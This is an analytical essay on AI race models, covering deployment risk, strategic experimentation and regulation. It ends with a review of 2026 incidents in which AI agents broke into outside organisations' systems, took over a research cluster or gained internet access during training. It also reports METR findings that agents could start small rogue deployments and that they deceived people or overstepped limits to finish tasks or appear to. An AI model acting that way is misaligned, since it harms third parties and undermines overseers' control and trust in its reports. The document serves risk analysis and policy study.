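In one of the draft's examples, the basic version carries an 11% chance of disaster for a laggard at level 1 and a 1% chance for a state at level 2. Each state has a 1% chance per period of learning more. The next table adds a parameter, *a*, set to 13%.

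| Enmity | What the laggard does | Risk of disaster, one state behind | Risk of disaster, both at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits until the technology is safe | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Waits until it catches up, then tries the basic version | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | Tries at once | 44% | 7% |

*Calculated from the model's rules.*

At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard tries to use the technology immediately, even though 11 of every 13 attempts that have any effect end in disaster. Helping it catch up would make both states safer. At lower enmity, catching up does not help, and in general it can raise the risk, because a state that was holding back starts to use the technology.

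Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for cases where the cautious version is safe enough, the most capable version is moderately dangerous, and learning is either slow or fast. They study the equilibrium with the lowest risk, so real states could end up in a riskier one.

Safety research can also backfire in this model. In another example, enmity is 0.3 and the states' most capable versions carry a 21% chance of disaster. Both states hold back while one is behind, and the total risk is about 4%. If research cuts that chance to 16%, both states use their most capable versions immediately, and the total risk rises to about 17%. A further large improvement would bring the total down again.

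As in the winner-only models, nobody tries the technology after one state has succeeded. This assumption may or may not be realistic, depending on what the winner can do to the others.

### Can the winner stop the others?

The strongest reason to think so is that the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual argument that AGI could automate most work, including research, and that the resulting economic and technological superiority would lead to military superiority. If AI systems also sped up AI research, a small lead could become very large before anybody caught up. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues fear that such a system could find an enemy's nuclear submarines or build a missile defence without gaps.

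Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that finishing first would be enough. A system thirty steps ahead might dominate one fifteen steps ahead without being able to dominate one at step twenty-nine. The winner would then need a wide lead, and rivals have several ways to narrow it:

- They can train their own models on the answers of the leader's model, a technique called distillation.
- They can steal the model. On a five-level scale of security, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3, while only level 5 would stop the most determined attacks by well-resourced states.
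- They can sabotage the leader's data centres, or threaten to attack them.

An intelligence explosion could outpace all of these, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such rapid progress would also make the developer more likely to lose control of its system. They don't regard any of this as conclusive, since better algorithms might let a leader extend its lead and AI might improve the defences of the companies that own it.

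Rendall and colleagues add that a state gains nothing from its lead if it loses control of its system, because the system might then become the dominant power. In a race model, this outcome is part of the winner's own chance of catastrophe. It ends the race, but it gives no reason to hope that the first system will protect everyone from the second.

The winner-only assumption requires only that the winner can prevent or withstand dangerous deployments by others, not that it dominates the world. The winner might persuade rivals to stop, give them access to a safe system, or use its own system to strengthen everybody's defences. Force is less promising. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity, though either might risk it if a rival were about to gain a decisive advantage. A company has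 even fewer means of stopping a competitor unless a government helps.

The winner may be able to block some of the risk from the runners-up's systems, but not all of it. If five developers' systems each carry a 10% risk, the total risk depends on how much of the runners-up's risk the winner's system removes.

| Share of later risk that the winner removes | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
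| Half | 27% |
| Nine tenths | 14% |
| All (winner-only risk) | 10% |

Counting only the risk from the winner's deployment is a good approximation if the winner can remove nearly all the later risk, but it misses most of the total risk if the winner removes only half.

### How far behind are the others?

The best measurements of a lead in AI compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests, the gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about three months in October 2025.

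For cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, estimates of the lag are a little higher. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, reported that two Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's cyber measure, published in October 2026, put it at six to seven months.

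These figures don't show a clear trend, since the general lag grew slightly while AISI's cyber lag shrank. They may also be too low. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it adds that poor hosting of open models could inflate the gap on the private tests. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, notes that standard tests use simple set-ups rather than the software tools that developers train their models to use. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, found that this newer Chinese model performed significantly below the most recent leading models.

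The gap between rival closed models can be smaller than that. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155, all released between February and April 2026. The margins of error are wider than the differences between these four scores. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 152.

At this pace of progress, several other developers, and then anyone with suitable computers, can run a system as capable as the leader's within months. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so the number of people who might deploy it has no clear limit.

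The same lag could matter much more if progress became much faster. In Gan's takeoff scenario, a lab three months behind is only halfway up the capability scale when the leader reaches the top. That gap might give the leader a decisive advantage, if it still controlled its system and knew how to use those three months.

### What a runner-up has to lose

Once a rival has won safely, a runner-up has no first place left to hurry for. It already has whatever the rival's victory is worth to it, L, and deploying its own system would add some further benefit b. If the system has a chance q of causing a catastrophe that destroys everything, the runner-up deploys when

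(1 − q)(L + b) > L, which simplifies to q < b / (L + b).

With L at 0.5 and b at 0.1, the runner-up accepts a risk of up to 17%. In the three-team example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, the second team was willing to win with a 90% chance of disaster. After losing, it would accept at most 50%, even if its system gave back everything it had lost by coming second. So the safety of that system matters again, both to the world and to the team, which can take time to improve it.

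The runner-up still ignores the winner's stake. If the winner's position is worth 1 and the second system doesn't change it, the two developers together gain from a second deployment only when q is below 0.1/1.6, or about 6%. When q is between 6% and 17%, the runner-up deploys even though the two together would be better off if the runner-up waited.

Deployments by other runners-up reduce both sides of the comparison equally, so they don't make any one runner-up more careful. Four runners-up could each reasonably accept a 10% risk and, together with the winner, produce the 41% total risk.

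### Spending a lead on protection

A developer with a four-month lead can use the time to make its own system safer or to protect the world against the systems that will follow. For comparison, suppose that both kinds of work reduce cumulative hazard at Gan's rate of safety learning, so that four months of either removes about 29% of the hazard it targets. Suppose also that there are five developers, each with a 10% risk of catastrophe.

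| How the leader spends four months | If only the winner deploys | If all five deploy |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys at once | 10% | 41% |
| On the safety of its own system | 7% | 39% |
| On protection against later systems | 10% | 33% |

Under winner-only risk, the leader should spend the whole lead on its own system. When the others deploy too, protection reduces cumulative hazard four times as much as that work does, because it lowers the danger from four systems instead of one. Work that does both, such as a safety method that the leader gives away, would reduce it even more, bringing the total risk down to 31%.

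Computer security already has a practical example of this kind of protection. A leading model can find flaws in widely used software, and the makers can fix them before an open model of equal skill appears. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare. Users also have to receive the fixes. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

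### Does publishing everything end the race?

If a lead disappears after a few months anyway, developers could give it up from the start. Gan studies an idealized form of open source in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings and all labs work from the same frontier.

The prize and the hazard externality drive the ordinary race between Gan's three labs. With immediate publication, one lab's research speeds up all three equally, so no lab can get ahead and the prize gives none of them a reason to hurry. Speed still brings earlier profit, but a lab that speeds up alone changes the shared arrival date by only a third as much as all three speeding up together. It also changes the shared hazard by only a third as much. Because the benefit and the hazard shrink by the same factor, each lab faces the same trade-off as the industry as a whole and settles on the pace of the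 common rule, with a 6% probability of catastrophe. Removing only the prize contest, while each lab keeps its own frontier, leaves a probability of 12%.

The result depends on labs publishing everything immediately. Gan notes that a delay gives the publishing lab a head start, and that private research outside the shared frontier gives labs a reason to speed up again. By Gan's formula, a four-month head start over two equal rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 40%. If labs released models at today's lag, much of the contest would therefore remain.

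Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. Stafford and colleagues suggest that openness could make a race between hostile states either safer or more dangerous. A capable laggard might take fewer risks once it has caught up. But a laggard that was too weak to try could become strong enough to compete by taking risks, and a leader that expects to lose its advantage may take more risks while it still has it.

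Publication also doesn't limit who deploys. Gan assigns one hazard to the shared frontier and assumes that the danger ends when the labs finish. If three labs each deployed their own version of the finished system, each carrying an independent 10% risk of catastrophe, the total risk from deployment alone would be about 27%. Outsiders who used the published findings could add to it.

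## What if nobody knows how dangerous the work is?

In the models so far, each developer's accident rate is known. Nobody can measure it in advance for AI development, so developers learn about the danger partly by doing the work and seeing whether anything goes wrong. If they can see one another's results, they also learn from their rivals' work.

### Trials that everyone can see

Economists call this situation strategic experimentation. Each player divides its effort between a safe option, whose payoff it knows, and a risky option, which may be better or worse. The risky option has the same quality for every player, so one player's results help the others judge it.

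Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris described two opposing effects in a 1999 paper. Under the free-rider effect, players leave trials to others because they can learn from the results without bearing the burden themselves. Under the encouragement effect, a player continues its trials past the point where it would have stopped alone, because a good result may persuade the others to resume theirs. They found that the free-rider effect dominates.

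In a 2005 model by Keller, Rady and Cripps, a good risky option occasionally produces a breakthrough and a bad one never does, so a single success proves the option is good. In *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010), bad options sometimes succeed too, so a success only suggests that the option is good. People in both models learn from successes, but with a dangerous technology the event to watch for is an accident.

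### Machines that may break down

*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) replaces the successes with failures. Its example is the aircraft industry's move from nickel-cadmium to lighter lithium-ion batteries. Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing several fires on Boeing's 787.

In the model, a safe machine costs s per unit of time. A risky machine costs nothing to run but breaks down at random, and each breakdown costs h on average. The breakdown rate is λ₁ if the risky machines are faulty and a lower λ₀ if they are sound. On average, risky machines cost less than safe ones if they are sound and more if they are faulty. Every player sees every breakdown, but only the player whose machine failed pays for it.

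Let b be the players' shared belief that the machines are faulty. While nothing breaks, the odds of a fault shrink by a factor of e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀)m), where m is the total running time of all the machines, so two machines teach the players twice as fast as one. A breakdown raises the belief at once to

λ₁b / (λ₁b + λ₀(1 − b)).

If faulty machines fail four times as often as sound ones, one breakdown raises the probability we assign to a machine being faulty from 50% to 80%. If sound machines never fail, one breakdown raises any nonzero probability to 100%.

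Keller and Rady solve this second case first. The best joint policy is to run the risky machines until one breaks and then use the safe ones for good. With N players and a discount rate r, this beats playing safe from the start when b is below

(r + Nλ₁)s / [(rh + Ns)λ₁].

In their numerical example, r is 1, s is 2, h is 8 and λ₁ is 1. A player that could never switch back would accept the risky machine only if b were below 25%. The threshold rises to 40% for a single player that can switch back, 50% for two cooperating players and 57% for three. Being able to stop after bad news makes players more willing to start, and a larger group finds out sooner whether the machine is dangerous and spreads the loss from the first failure across more players.

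Players that choose separately do less testing.

| Belief that the machines are faulty | Two players acting together | Two players choosing separately |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both run risky machines | Both run risky machines |
| 33% to 46% | Both run risky machines | Each uses part of its capacity |
| 46% to 50% | Both run risky machines | Neither does |
| Above 50% | Neither does | Neither does |

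*Calculated from Keller and Rady's formulas for their numerical example.*

When two players choosing separately believe there is a 40% chance that the risky machine is dangerous, each puts only 29% of its capacity into it, because it would rather learn from the other's testing. A lone player would stop testing at 40%, but the encouragement effect keeps some testing going up to 46%, because every quiet week makes the other player more willing to share the testing.

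In some equilibria the players take turns testing. One starts when the machines look most dangerous, and the other takes over if nothing breaks. In the most unequal of these equilibria, the player that waited ends up worse off, because it pays for the later testing and gains nothing from the earlier round.

### Why bad news works differently

In the breakthrough models, players grow more pessimistic as time passes without a success, and they wind down their trials. In *Breakdowns*, players are reassured as time passes without a breakdown, so those who begin cautiously put in more effort until they are all working at full capacity, and they stop only if a breakdown occurs.

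The encouragement effect also disappears if one breakthrough proves that the option is good. The player that achieves it has nothing left to learn from the others, so it has no reason to persevere in the hope of bringing them back. The effect remains if one failure proves that the option is faulty, because players are then hoping for periods without a failure. Each such period is only weak evidence that the option is good, so they can still learn from one another.

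In this model, players who choose separately would refuse a free but weak signal about the machines when their beliefs are in the middle range, because it would change how much testing the others did.

Keller and Rady's model leaves out most of what makes an AI race dangerous. It has no prize for being first, one player's breakdown doesn't hurt the others, and everyone survives to use the evidence.

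### When the first breakdown is the last

If the breakdown is the catastrophe itself, the players can't switch to the safe machine afterwards, and they learn nothing from the failure. The players can learn only from survival, which is always evidence in favour of continuing.

A developer therefore cannot justify a dangerous project by what it would learn about the danger. If nothing else changes, a year without a catastrophe gives it no reason to stop work that was worth starting. The chance to stop later doesn't make a project more worth starting either, because no warning comes before a catastrophe. The evidence can only affect developers that held back, which may join once others have survived.

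The next example is an illustration and does not come from any of these papers. Suppose there is an even chance that the work carries an accident rate of 2% per project-month and an even chance that it is harmless. After m project-months without a catastrophe, the belief that the work is dangerous is

b = 0.5 × e^(−0.02m) / (0.5 + 0.5 × e^(−0.02m)),

and the chance that the catastrophe would have happened by then is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.02m)).

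| Projects running for 18 months | Probability of catastrophe | Belief in danger if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 41% |
| 2 | 26% | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% |
| 10 | 49% | 3% |

Three projects teach the survivors more than one does, but they more than double the risk. Out of 100 such worlds with three projects, 50 are dangerous and 33 of those end in catastrophe. The 67 that remain include 17 dangerous ones, which is where the 25% comes from. In general, if the belief was b₀ at the start and P is the risk taken so far, the belief after survival is

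(b₀ − P) / (1 − P).

This formula doesn't depend on the number of projects or their pace. If the only evidence of safety is that no catastrophe has happened, lowering the belief that the work is dangerous from 50% to 10% requires taking a 44% chance of catastrophe, whether one project runs for years or twenty run for a few months.

Uncertainty about the rate also lowers the total risk. If the rate is equally likely to be 2% or zero, the risk from three projects is 33%, compared with 42% if the rate is known to be 1%. This is because surviving the early months makes it more likely that the work is harmless, so the expected danger of the later months is lower.

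If extra developers shorten the race, as they do in the two-rate race, the number of developers doesn't affect the risk here either. If each identical developer has a progress rate of 4% a month, the risk is half of 2/6, or 16.7%, however many developers there are, and the belief that the work is dangerous is 40% at the finish. With more developers, the race reaches the same risk and the same evidence sooner.

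### Whose survival counts as evidence

The table assumes that all the projects share one unknown rate but have separate accidents. Other assumptions change what each project contributes.

| Three projects for 18 months | Probability of catastrophe | Belief in danger if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| One unknown rate for all, separate accidents | 33% | 25% |
| A separate unknown rate for each project | 39% | 41% for each project |
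| One unknown threshold for all | 15% | 41% |

In the second row, each developer uses its own methods, and one developer's survival is no evidence about another's. The world bears more risk, and people learn less about how dangerous each project is.

In the third row, the other two projects are always behind the leader, so under a common threshold they add no risk. They also add no information, because everyone already knows that the ground they cover is safe. An observer who counted all 54 project-months as evidence would estimate the probability of danger at 25% when it should be 41%.

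Survival so far is also weak evidence about the danger of stronger systems than those that already exist. In Gan's takeoff scenario, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three of 18 months. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this scenario is right and a 50% chance that the work is harmless. After 15 quiet months, the probability that the work is dangerous has fallen from 50% to 41%, but the chance of catastrophe in the next three months is 27%. Developers that grow bolder with each quiet month, as the players in *Breakdowns* do, would be speeding up just as the hazard rose.

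### Learning while holding back

Very few papers apply breakdown models to AI races. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists three works on learning about a technology's harms and three on races between developers, with none in both groups. In Stafford and colleagues' model, two rival states learn to use the technology more safely, but they know the chance of disaster at every stage. The calculations above are therefore a guess at what a combined model would show, and they leave out how developers would change their behaviour as their beliefs changed.

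The closest work studies how fast a society should adopt a risky technology when there is no race. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) considers an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. A disaster may occur, in which the technology turns out to have harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The longer no disaster occurs, the less likely it seems that one ever will.

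The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster later, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do least harm. In their example, the believed probability of a disaster starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if one is coming, half the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Under their updating rule, the believed probability of a disaster falls to about 3% by full adoption in the first case and 1% in the second.

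A better technology can spread more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster improvement makes it worse to be stuck with the technology. Most of the benefits also come further in the future, so a few years' delay loses little. When the possible damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

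Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early. They may also adopt in the wrong order, if a disaster would hurt them least in the sectors where it would hurt the public most. A single tax on using the technology delays adoption but cannot correct the order, which a temporary ban in the most sensitive sectors can do. Acemoglu and Lensman show that there is always some ban of this kind that is better than leaving firms alone.

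How this applies to a race depends on where the evidence comes from. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the disaster arrives on the same date however many sectors have adopted the technology, so a society that holds back learns as quickly as one that rushes. They chose this for simplicity and suggest that early adoption might raise the risk or speed up learning. Under additive hazard, a month without disaster during a complete pause gives no evidence about how dangerous the work is. The benefit of a pause then has to come from safety research or from tests that are less dangerous than the work itself.

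How much safety research would achieve is also unknown, and Gan studies this uncertainty. A regulator wants to promise that the industry's hazard will never exceed 4.9% a month, and that no capability milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival cannot overtake. It must choose its rule before it learns how much protection a month of safety research provides.

The two promises, to keep the hazard below a ceiling and to delay the takeoff by at most 12 months, can conflict. Without any protection, the most advanced system in Gan's scenario would carry a hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve the hazard nearly six times. If all computing power goes to safety and the research is as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes 17.2 months. The takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, so with the 12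 months of delay it can last at most 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep both promises.

Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay, in which the labs spend a year on safety research alone and then follow the ordinary development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the path uses an eighth of the available computing power instead of half, and the rest can go into more safety research. The policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. At that productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

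Better evidence about safety research would make the guarantee cheaper. A regulator that was sure safety research was as productive as assumed could require 7.5 months of learning instead of 12, at a cost to customers of 4.1%. But Gan's regulator never revises its beliefs, and the rival is only a fixed deadline. The assumed productivity is also based on the same illustrative figures as Gan's model of racing labs.

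### Would a small accident slow the race?

Developers would run much less risk learning how dangerous the work is from survivable accidents than from survival alone. In the earlier example of three projects with an even chance of danger, suppose that dangerous work also causes lesser accidents at a rate of 20% per project-month, ten times as often as it causes the catastrophe, and that harmless work causes none. If all three developers stop for good after the first lesser accident, the risk of catastrophe falls from 33% to about 4.5%, because a lesser accident comes first in ten out of eleven dangerous cases.

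The benefit depends on which accidents developers see and how they respond. If each developer hides its own accidents and stops only its own project, the risk is about 12%. If they all ignore the accidents, the risk stays at 33%.

Tan doubts that a warning of this kind would slow the race. Many people expect a limited disaster, such as a model cutting power to hospitals while balancing an electricity grid, to be a "Chernobyl moment" that brings about global cooperation. Tan replies that such an event would make states expect a catastrophe to be worse, but that the size of the catastrophe cancels out of the decision to deploy first. A warning would slow the race only if it led governments to impose liability or share the prize.

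A warning can also raise the perceived chance of catastrophe, and this effect doesn't cancel out completely. With a deployment cost of 10, the threshold in Tan's formula rises from 12.5 to 20 when that chance rises from 20% to 50%. States would hold back longer, though perhaps not much longer if the value of AGI is growing quickly.

Under additive hazard, a warning that raises every developer's accident rate gives slower developers more reason to drop out. In the earlier table on dropping out, a trailing developer with a progress rate of 2% stayed in the race. If a warning doubled its accident rate and its rivals' combined rate from 2% to 4%, it would do better to drop out.

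Neither of two equally fast developers would stop alone, but a warning could help them stop together. In the earlier example of a joint stop, two such developers each had a progress rate of 10%. Suppose each also assigns a value of 0.6 to a world in which both have stopped.

| Outcome for one developer | Accident rate of 2% each | Accident rate of 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.625 | 0.375 |
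| It stops alone | 0.417 | 0.250 |
| It continues after the other has stopped | 0.833 | 0.500 |
| Both stop | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Before the warning, both developers prefer to race. Afterwards, each still loses by stopping alone, but each does best if both stop, so neither would gain by breaking a joint stop. They would still need a way to agree and to see that the other had stopped. This supports the people who expect cooperation, but only if the warning is severe enough to raise the developers' estimate of their own accident rate by a large factor.

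The result reverses if developers blame the accident on the rival that had it. In Tan's model, a state deploys sooner if it comes to believe its rival's system is more dangerous than its own. Keller and Rady rule out this response by assuming that all the machines are the same kind, so a battery fire on one company's aircraft is equally strong evidence that every company's batteries are dangerous. AI developers with different training methods could more easily tell themselves that the other company was at fault.

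## Which assumption fits AI development as it stands?

In 2026 AI developers had a series of survivable accidents. In most of them, AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks by themselves, entered other organisations' systems without permission. These accidents are some evidence of which developers endanger others, and at what stage of their work.

### The accidents of 2026

The largest incident happened at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models' hacking ability in July when agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took limited private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents had been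 breaking the rules of their environments in training runs since May, and OpenAI later found that this had become more frequent during a run that contributed to the model.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt also spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident for METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their investigation offers little independent evidence about the training runs of May and June.

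Anthropic then searched its own records and published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations in 6 of 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, and an internal research model broke into a third company's application. By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control': Stuart Russell's warning about AI agents rings true*.

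The contractor Irregular provided the environments for the three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*.

On 20 September a model that OpenAI was still training gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

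| Case | Developer's position | Phase | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | At or near the front | Internal tests, after warning signs in training | Hugging Face's servers and some private data; OpenAI's own research cluster |
| Anthropic, from April | At or near the front | Tests with safeguards reduced | Systems and data of outside organisations |
| Google and Meta | Close to the front | Tests at a contractor | Hacking incidents |
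| OpenAI, 20 September | At or near the front | Training | Limited internet access |
| Moonshot, August | Some months behind | Outside test after release | None reported |
| ROME, linked to Alibaba, December 2025 | Behind | Research | Attempted cryptocurrency mining |

The positions are approximate because the models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta released in the spring were nearly level on Epoch AI's index, and unreleased models are harder to rank. The model behind most of the Hugging Face activity was unreleased.

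The two cases from trailing developers are weak evidence. The press first reported the Moonshot case as an escape, for example in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* (Moon, 2026). AI Under Heaven's *Who's Afraid of Kimi-K3?* explains that the model only read test answers on a public website, and that the testers later acknowledged their own settings had permitted the access. In the ROME case, researchers noticed the model trying to mine cryptocurrency, but the Hindustan Times does not mention any damage.

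### Working systems that nobody has released

Internal deployment is the stage between training and release in which a developer's own staff use a model for work such as writing code or running experiments. A model may never go beyond this stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of November 2026, treats it as separate from research and external deployment. According to IT之家's account of the statement, the risk increases at this stage because staff can connect a model to the wider internet, company messages, code and infrastructure.

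The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues has no stage in which a company uses an AI system internally before the race is won. Such a system already does work for the company and may help it move faster. Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI had been using GPT-6.2 Astra internally before releasing it in November. It is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement.

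METR studied this stage in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

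METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case where agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. Its findings apply to four competing companies. METR argues for assessing a whole company at regular intervals instead of a single model at release.

### Does harm before release rule out the winner-only assumption?

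The assumption that only the winner's finished system can cause harm does not fit what happened at four companies, where work on other systems caused harm. In some respects, the models were more dangerous in the laboratory than they would have been after release. Anthropic ran its tests without the usual safeguards, to measure what the models could do, and says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that the guardrails on its products would have detected the July incident as unsafe. These are the companies' own judgements, but they suggest that release is not the moment of greatest danger, at least for this kind of accident.

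A defender of the assumption can reply that none of these accidents was a catastrophe and that systems able to cause one may not exist until late in the race.

How reassuring the absence of a catastrophe is depends on why none happened. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. As an illustration, if each incident were an independent trial with the same chance of becoming a catastrophe, 80 trials without one would rule out, at the 95% confidence level, only chances above about 3.7% per incident. The real chance was probably far lower, because METR had found that agents could not sustain a large rogue deployment. But this reassurance depends on the limits of the agents' abilities in early 2026, and those abilities are growing.

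People close to the incidents disagree about how to interpret them. OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, attributes the incidents in his company's tests to its own configuration error, which he says it fixed the same day. He puts the chance of human extinction by the end of the decade very close to zero.

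If the accidents were only configuration errors, developers could perhaps remove the danger of unfinished systems before those systems became strong enough to cause a catastrophe, and winner-only risk would be a fair approximation. OpenAI's experience gives reason to doubt this. It announced stricter isolation and monitoring on 26 August, and less than four weeks later another model in training gained access to the internet. That incident was much smaller, and OpenAI stopped the work, so the new controls may have helped, but they did not prevent every accident.

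A more modest defence is to treat the first internal use of a sufficiently powerful system as the "deployment" in the race model. This keeps the idea of one decisive system but gives up the claim that release is the dangerous event. Outsiders also may not know which developer was first to use such a system internally.

### Only the leader, or every project?

The severity of the cases gives some support to frontier hazard. The worst accident involved a highly capable model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, while the two cases from developers further behind caused no known harm. METR also expected the danger to grow with capability. If a catastrophe requires abilities that only the most advanced system has, the leader may account for nearly all of the risk.

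Capability and harm are only loosely linked, though. Among Anthropic's three July cases, the oldest model did the most damage and continued after recognising that its target was real. The newest, the internal research model, stopped when it reached that conclusion. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. OpenAI's figures show that the task also matters. The July test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents that caused most of the trouble also used unusually large amounts of computation. So the accident rate depends partly on what a developer asks its models to do and for how long, and a trailing developer with enough computing power could run its models the same way.

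Under the additive assumption, too, each developer's accident rate can rise with its own capability, as it does in Gan's model. Frontier hazard differs in assuming that a rival close behind adds nothing to the risk. In 2026, rivals that were close together each did harm, and to different organisations. Anthropic's models entered outside systems both before and during the summer in which OpenAI's did, and neither company's accident removed the risk of one at the other. Separate mistakes describe accidents of this kind better than a common threshold does.

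One contractor's error contributed to incidents at four companies, so the mistakes were not fully independent. Adding the companies' accident rates as if they were unrelated would overstate the chance that at least one of them has an accident. The error still had more chances to do harm because four companies used the contractor, but a single fix at the contractor could also lower every customer's accident rate.

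Frontier hazard may still be the right assumption for a catastrophe. If a catastrophe depends on a common threshold, nobody has crossed it yet, and smaller accidents are little evidence of where it lies. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to match the abilities behind the July incident soon. The two assumptions differ on whether that would add danger.

There is the least evidence about trailing developers. Few of them have reported accidents, which could mean that weaker systems do less harm or that smaller companies search less and publish less. Accidents can go unreported because nobody looks for them. Anthropic found its cases only when it searched after OpenAI's disclosure, and of the three organisations affected, the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

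The record of accidents during development best fits an additive hazard, in which each developer adds risk at a rate that depends on its capability, its controls and how it uses its models. The idea that a catastrophe would arise in the same way is an inference. The main reason to accept it is that the stronger models of the coming years will go through the same phases of work.

### What a regulator would watch

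The choice of assumption determines where a regulator with limited staff should look.

| Assumption | What to watch | Which 2026 cases that would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-only deployment risk | The release decision of the developer about to finish first | None |
| Runner-up deployment | Every release, including open models | Moonshot |
| Frontier hazard | The leader's training, testing and internal use | OpenAI's, if OpenAI was in front |
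| Additive hazard | Training, testing and internal use at every large project | All, except perhaps ROME |

Frontier hazard is easier to regulate than additive hazard because the regulator only has to watch one company at a time. But the regulator has to know which company is ahead, counting unreleased models. When four companies are nearly level, watching only the apparent leader saves little work and could mean watching the wrong company.

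The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. These duties depend partly on the amount of computation used in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's own policy does not use this criterion. The duties therefore reach every sufficiently large project, whether or not it leads, which is roughly the coverage one would want under the additive assumption. But they apply to models that a company places on the European market, and Article 2 excludes research and testing before that point, though a company preparing a model for sale may still have to assess it earlier. The duties probably don't cover an internal research model that the company never sells, like the one behind most of the July activity.

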